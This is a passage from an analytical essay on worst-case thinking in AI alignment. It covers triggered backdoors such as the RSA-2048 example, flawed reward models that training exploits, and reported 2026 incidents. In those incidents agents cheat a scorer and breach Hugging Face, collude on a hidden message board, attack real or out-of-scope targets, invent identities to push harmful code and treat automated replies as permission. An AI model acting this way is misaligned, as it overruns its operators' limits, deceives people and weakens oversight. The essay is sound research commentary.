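A reader of Christiano's 2018 proposal objected that a policy might meet the worst-case standard without anyone being able to know it. The reader saw a problem with each of the three methods Christiano had suggested. Adversarial training has to find every way the policy could fail, because a single missed failure could cause a catastrophe. A proof requires an exact definition of failure, which nobody has for complex tasks. A developer who looks inside the model can't be sure that her tools reveal every danger in a form she can understand.

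Christiano had conceded much of this. He imagined that finding the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds of searching, so the 20th would take 12 days and the 30th 34 years. The real world is far more complex than any training process, so it will produce some failures that the developer's search did not find.

Testing on ordinary inputs is no easier. Hubinger considers a policy that behaved acceptably in *n* training steps and will then take *m* steps in use, with inputs from the same distribution. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one unacceptable action in use is:

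*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 3,000 clean tests, the mail assistant would have a 99.7 percent chance of at least one unacceptable action among its first million messages. The operator would need about 99 million clean tests to reduce that chance to 1 percent. Hubinger notes that the prospects are better if a disaster requires several unacceptable actions.

Some inputs can't appear in any test. Hubinger repeats Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has published. A policy that misbehaves only when it reads those factors would pass every test, because no tester can write them down, but it could fail as soon as somebody publishes them. Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training to get around this problem, and Hubinger develops the proposal. The attacker in the training loop only has to describe a dangerous kind of input, such as one that contains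 the factors. A more capable version of the policy then estimates how likely such inputs are to occur in use and how likely the policy is to behave unacceptably on them, and training penalises the policy accordingly. This works only if the more capable version is trustworthy and can judge the policy without running it on those inputs.

Another answer is to estimate the chance of failure without finding an example of it, as Wu and Hilton tried to do with tiny models. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a team of testers as a process that produces inputs, and discusses how to estimate the chance that it produces a catastrophic one. A developer with a good enough estimate could compare that chance with the possible damage.

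Christiano also replied that a proof might not be much of a burden if the required property is easy to satisfy. For example, the operator can guarantee that the assistant never deletes a file by not giving it a tool for deleting files. The objection therefore applies mainly to policies that need dangerous powers to do their job. For those, a search that finds no unacceptable behavior is only weak evidence that the policy always behaves acceptably.

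### Different reasons for assuming the worst

People may have quite different reasons for saying that a developer should assume the worst. Buck Shlegeris, one of Ziegler's co-authors, distinguished these reasons in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021). The table lists five of them, each with the reply he thinks it supports when somebody calls a danger far-fetched.

| Reason | Example | Reply to "that's far-fetched" |
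|---|---|---|
| Something is optimising against you | An AI with bad aims looks for a harmful action that its ten human reviewers will miss | Such actions are rare, but the AI is looking for them |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | Most of the policies that training could produce have the wrong aims | It isn't far-fetched, and we should discuss the proportions |
| A solution should work everywhere | Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message | Perhaps, but a solution to this case also covers easier ones |
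| Work does the most good in bad cases | A researcher who expects things to go well prepares for a future in which disaster is an even chance | Agreed, but this is where extra work helps most |
| Many unlikely problems add up | A terrorist joins the team that labels the training data | It probably won't happen, but it's worth preventing |

Shlegeris also mentions that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans. Only some of these reasons are predictions. The cryptographer doesn't believe that someone reads every message, so evidence that spying is rare wouldn't change her mind. But someone who thinks most possible policies have bad aims is making a claim about frequencies, and evidence about those frequencies should change his mind.

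For the fourth reason, Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as researchers make progress. The benefit of a little more progress is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of disaster, so it is about 25 times as large when *p* is 50 percent as when *p* is 1 percent. As for the fifth reason, 100 independent problems that each have a half-percent chance of causing a disaster have a 39 percent chance of causing at least one.

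Shlegeris wrote the post after noticing that he had confused the first two reasons. If a finished AI has bad aims, blocking some of its ways to pass a safety test achieves little, because it will look for others. But the training process doesn't search for ways to cause harm, and a rare bad policy can do harm only if training produces it. If half the policies that training could produce have good aims, the developer has about an even chance of getting one.

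### Pope's objection

In 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope used this distinction to attack the security mindset more broadly. He was replying to Yudkowsky, whose argument from counting inputs had made rare failures look alarming. Pope thought Yudkowsky had chosen the wrong field to learn from, though he still estimated the chance that AI would end in disaster at about 5 percent.

Pope considers computer security an unusual field. He argues that if its way of thinking helped with a wide range of problems, many more people would have practice in it. He distrusts analogies from any other discipline because machine learning has produced many results that surprised people inside and outside the field. He also points out that people don't try to raise children with good values by proving that no experience could corrupt them.

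His main argument is that a method that works 99 percent of the time should keep working that well if no attacker is trying to defeat it. If a filter stops 99 percent of new attacks, attackers study it and switch to the remaining 1 percent, and soon it stops almost none. But if a training method produces an AI with good values 99 percent of the time, nothing in the training process, including gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights), will adapt to make the method fail.

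Pope accepts that a released model will face hostile users, but he says the attack comes from the users. ChatGPT doesn't steer an ordinary conversation towards the input that would make it break its own rules.

Pope also argues that having good values can't require perfect robustness, because extreme pain, starvation or exhaustion could make even a very good person act badly. He judges a person or an AI by whether it moves towards or away from situations that would break its values. People try to avoid being tortured into doing wrong, and an AI that knew its weaknesses and wanted to keep its values could likewise avoid dangerous inputs or ask for help. Pope thinks that training an AI to have this preference is much easier than training one that no input can corrupt, and that developers should concentrate on not creating a hostile AI.

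Pope defined the security mindset as the belief that intuitions from computer security are good guides to alignment research. A commenter on *why we mostly don't need to worry about AI*, a LessWrong post, objected that Schneier had meant something broader, since his first example was a mail-order ant farm. That is a fair point about the term, but it doesn't address the argument about the 99 percent.

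Pope's figure means that 99 of every 100 uses of the training method produce a policy with good values. A policy that acts well in 99 percent of its decisions would be much worse, since the mail assistant would mishandle 10,000 messages a day. Even on Pope's meaning, if 100 developers each used the method once and their results were independent, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one bad policy. Whether that is tolerable depends on what one bad policy could do, so Pope's argument doesn't remove Christiano's first premise. But it does show that the developer can treat the 1 percent as a risk to measure and reduce, and needn't expect it to grow as soon as she relies on the method.

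### Flaws that optimisation finds without malice

One reply to Pope is that a search can find flaws without any intent to do harm. *Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) illustrates this with numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. Each number has less than one chance in 10,000 of being above 4. But the largest of a million such numbers is almost certain to be above 4, even though nobody has tampered with them.

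His second illustration shows that a slight error in the goal can matter much more when the search is stronger. Among ten random numbers between 0 and 1, the one farthest from 0.499 will probably be near 0 or near 1, with about equal chances of each. Changing the goal to the number farthest from 0.501 makes almost no difference. But in a stronger search, over a million numbers, the one farthest from 0.499 is almost always near 1, while the one farthest from 0.501 is almost always near 0.

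Garrabrant concludes that researchers need a deep understanding of any system that optimises strongly. He doesn't ask for certainty that an AI is safe, which he calls an impossibly high standard.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI, whose researchers took part in the attack on KataGo, applied a similar argument to training in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Developers often use one model to help train another. For example, a helper model may predict how people would rate the main model's answers, and training rewards answers with high predicted ratings. As far as FAR.AI knew, every learned model that faced a well-resourced attack had failed, so the helper probably has flaws too. Training pushes the main model towards whatever the helper rates highly, including answers it rates highly by mistake.

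Suppose the mail assistant's operator uses a helper that wrongly gives top marks to 1 in 10,000 bad replies. This would hardly matter if the marks had no effect on the assistant's replies, but training tries many replies and makes the highly rated ones more likely. If the bad replies that get top marks are easier to write than good ones, the assistant will tend to learn to write them. FAR.AI observed that the "adversary" in such a case may be a fairly stupid process, such as gradient descent.

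The danger depends on how developers use the helper. FAR.AI subjectively rated the risk as high when the helper's judgement directly rewards the main model, and as low to medium for training that only copies human examples and for tools that only inspect a finished model. Even an inspection tool can create some selection pressure, because developers who abandon every training run it flags are selecting policies whose faults it misses. FAR.AI agreed with Pope on one point, that a main model with good aims might not be dangerous just because outsiders could fool it.

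Developers can reduce the problem by having people correct the helper during training. Customers use only the finished policy, so a flawed helper does no harm if that policy behaves well. But the policy may find the helper's mistakes faster than people can correct them.

Pope argues more generally that large models exploit flaws in their instructions less than one might fear. A model first trained on a huge amount of text tends to generalise from a few examples as people intended, while a model with less of this training more often learns a shortcut. He regards this as great progress. It is a reason to expect fewer exploited flaws, but it doesn't contradict Garrabrant, because a stronger search can still find the flaws that remain.

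### A policy that becomes the adversary

The other main reply is that training itself may create the adversary. A policy with the wrong aims could search for ways around its developers' safeguards, as a human attacker would. It might also behave well until it detected a sign that testing had ended. Hubinger mentions the date as one possible sign, since a model trained on text from the web could probably recognise a later date. A developer facing such a policy would have to assume it was looking for the inputs and actions her tests had missed.

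Pope agrees that the security mindset would be appropriate if developers faced a misaligned AI. But he says a misaligned AI that might exist in the future can't interfere with the research meant to prevent it. Developers would face that adversary only after they had failed to prevent it, so he considers prevention a non-adversarial problem.

In a public exchange, a critic accepted that the training process isn't plotting anything, but was concerned about what training searches for. Developers choose a goal and a set of examples, and training finds a policy that scores well on them. If most choices of goal and examples would fail to produce a good policy, developers need the security mindset when they make those choices, and have to ask in advance what a capable policy would do with the goal.

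The two sides therefore agree about more than their tone suggests, but they disagree about how often training produces a policy that works against its developers and whether developers would notice in time. Shlegeris's second reason for assuming the worst is also a claim about how common such policies are. Pope's figure of 99 percent was an illustration, and neither side had a measurement.

### Pressure to score

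In July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents were running in separate environments. Within four hours, they had developed a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to get the automated scorer to accept their cheating.

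TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. It quotes a security specialist who blames roughly 200 tasks that were impossible to solve. An agent's only chance of success on those tasks was to fool the scorer. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the attack became part of the agents' research into how to exploit the scoring system.

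The HuggingFace hack is close to what Garrabrant and FAR.AI had described. No outsider chose the inputs, and nobody told the agents to attack a real company. The scorer had flaws, and many capable agents searched for a high score. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) called the incident exactly what people had predicted, on several levels at once. That goes too far if the prediction is that AI systems will have lasting aims of their own and hide them, because pressure to score on impossible tasks would explain much of what the agents did without such aims.

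The number of agents also mattered. If each agent had only a 1 in 500 chance of starting to cheat in this way, there would be a 91 percent chance that at least one of 1,200 would do so. The others could then learn of it through a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Mother Jones describes one agent that tried to delay before others apparently persuaded it to run an experiment that would make it fail its own task. Some of the inputs that led agents to misbehave therefore came from other agents, a source that Pope's argument about training and his remarks on hostile users both leave out. At least one agent did refuse to take part because it considered the activity malicious, which is the kind of steering away that Pope hoped for.

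The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read far more material than people could have read in the time. Mother Jones quotes the report as saying that the investigators did not notice the model lying in its analysis but were "not confident" they would have detected it.

### Tests that were set up wrongly

Investigators can learn more about the tests than about the agents' aims from some incidents that month. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. An outside firm had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet, but Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. Claude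 could therefore reasonably take the real systems for part of the exercise.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000, but that rate doesn't measure how Claude behaves when it can reach a real target. Most of the runs may have had no internet connection, which would have made the failure impossible in them. The rate among connected runs could be far higher.

The three models also responded differently to signs that the targets were real. The oldest recognised that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 realised that it was on the live internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest, a research prototype, concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. The misconfiguration explains how all three reached real systems, but it doesn't excuse the oldest model for continuing once it knew the targets were real.

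The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in late July, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI ran one test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real targets outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused.

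AISI had also switched off safeguards meant to prevent misuse, so 10 in 122 isn't the rate customers should expect. But nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI described the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, and was unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

### What would show intent

AISI followed this up in September with a more controlled test on a simulated internet, where no real system was at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards against hacking switched off, completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2 percent of runs. The figure was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

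AISI then tightened the instructions to limit the agent to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed such attacks. These cases are stronger evidence against the model than the 29.2 percent, because unclear instructions can't easily explain them. Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automatic reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

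The failure rate rose from zero to 29.2 percent between one model and the next even though nobody had adapted an attack, which complicates Pope's argument. A developer can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work equally well on a more capable one. However, GPT-5.5 may have scored zero because the attack was too difficult for it, not because it had better aims. AISI's main caution was that models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation. A model that thinks nothing is real may attack more readily, while one that suspects a safety test may behave better than usual.

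By Christiano's standard, a model that attacks forbidden targets even occasionally behaves unacceptably, however good its work is on average. AISI noted that OpenAI's usual safeguards are designed to block such attacks. Christiano had advised developers who find one potential catastrophe to treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project, since training away the visible faults may leave hidden ones in place. OpenAI has since publicly released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. TRT Haber's Turkish-language report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* says that an earlier version of Astra solved AISI's hardest hacking test in just over five hours. AISI had expected to use that test for months.

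METR has proposed how investigators could look for motives. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, they would ask, among other things, whether an agent took active steps to deceive people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular parts of training. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

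The July incidents include deception and collusion, so the first two questions are partly answered. But an agent can deceive someone to finish its assigned task, just as a student can cheat on one exam without planning to cheat on everything. Finding that an agent has a lasting aim it hides from its developers would be different and much more worrying.

Reruns could help separate the two. Investigators could replace the impossible tasks with hard but solvable ones. If the cheating nearly disappeared, pressure to score would be the best explanation. They could also remove the scorer and tell the agents so. If the agents still worked to keep their message board hidden, a high score could no longer be the reason. Better evidence of a lasting aim would be agents that pursued the same forbidden goal across unrelated tasks, even though they performed worse on each task as a result. A policy that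 hid its aims well might behave properly in every rerun, so investigators would also need the access to its training data that METR has asked for.
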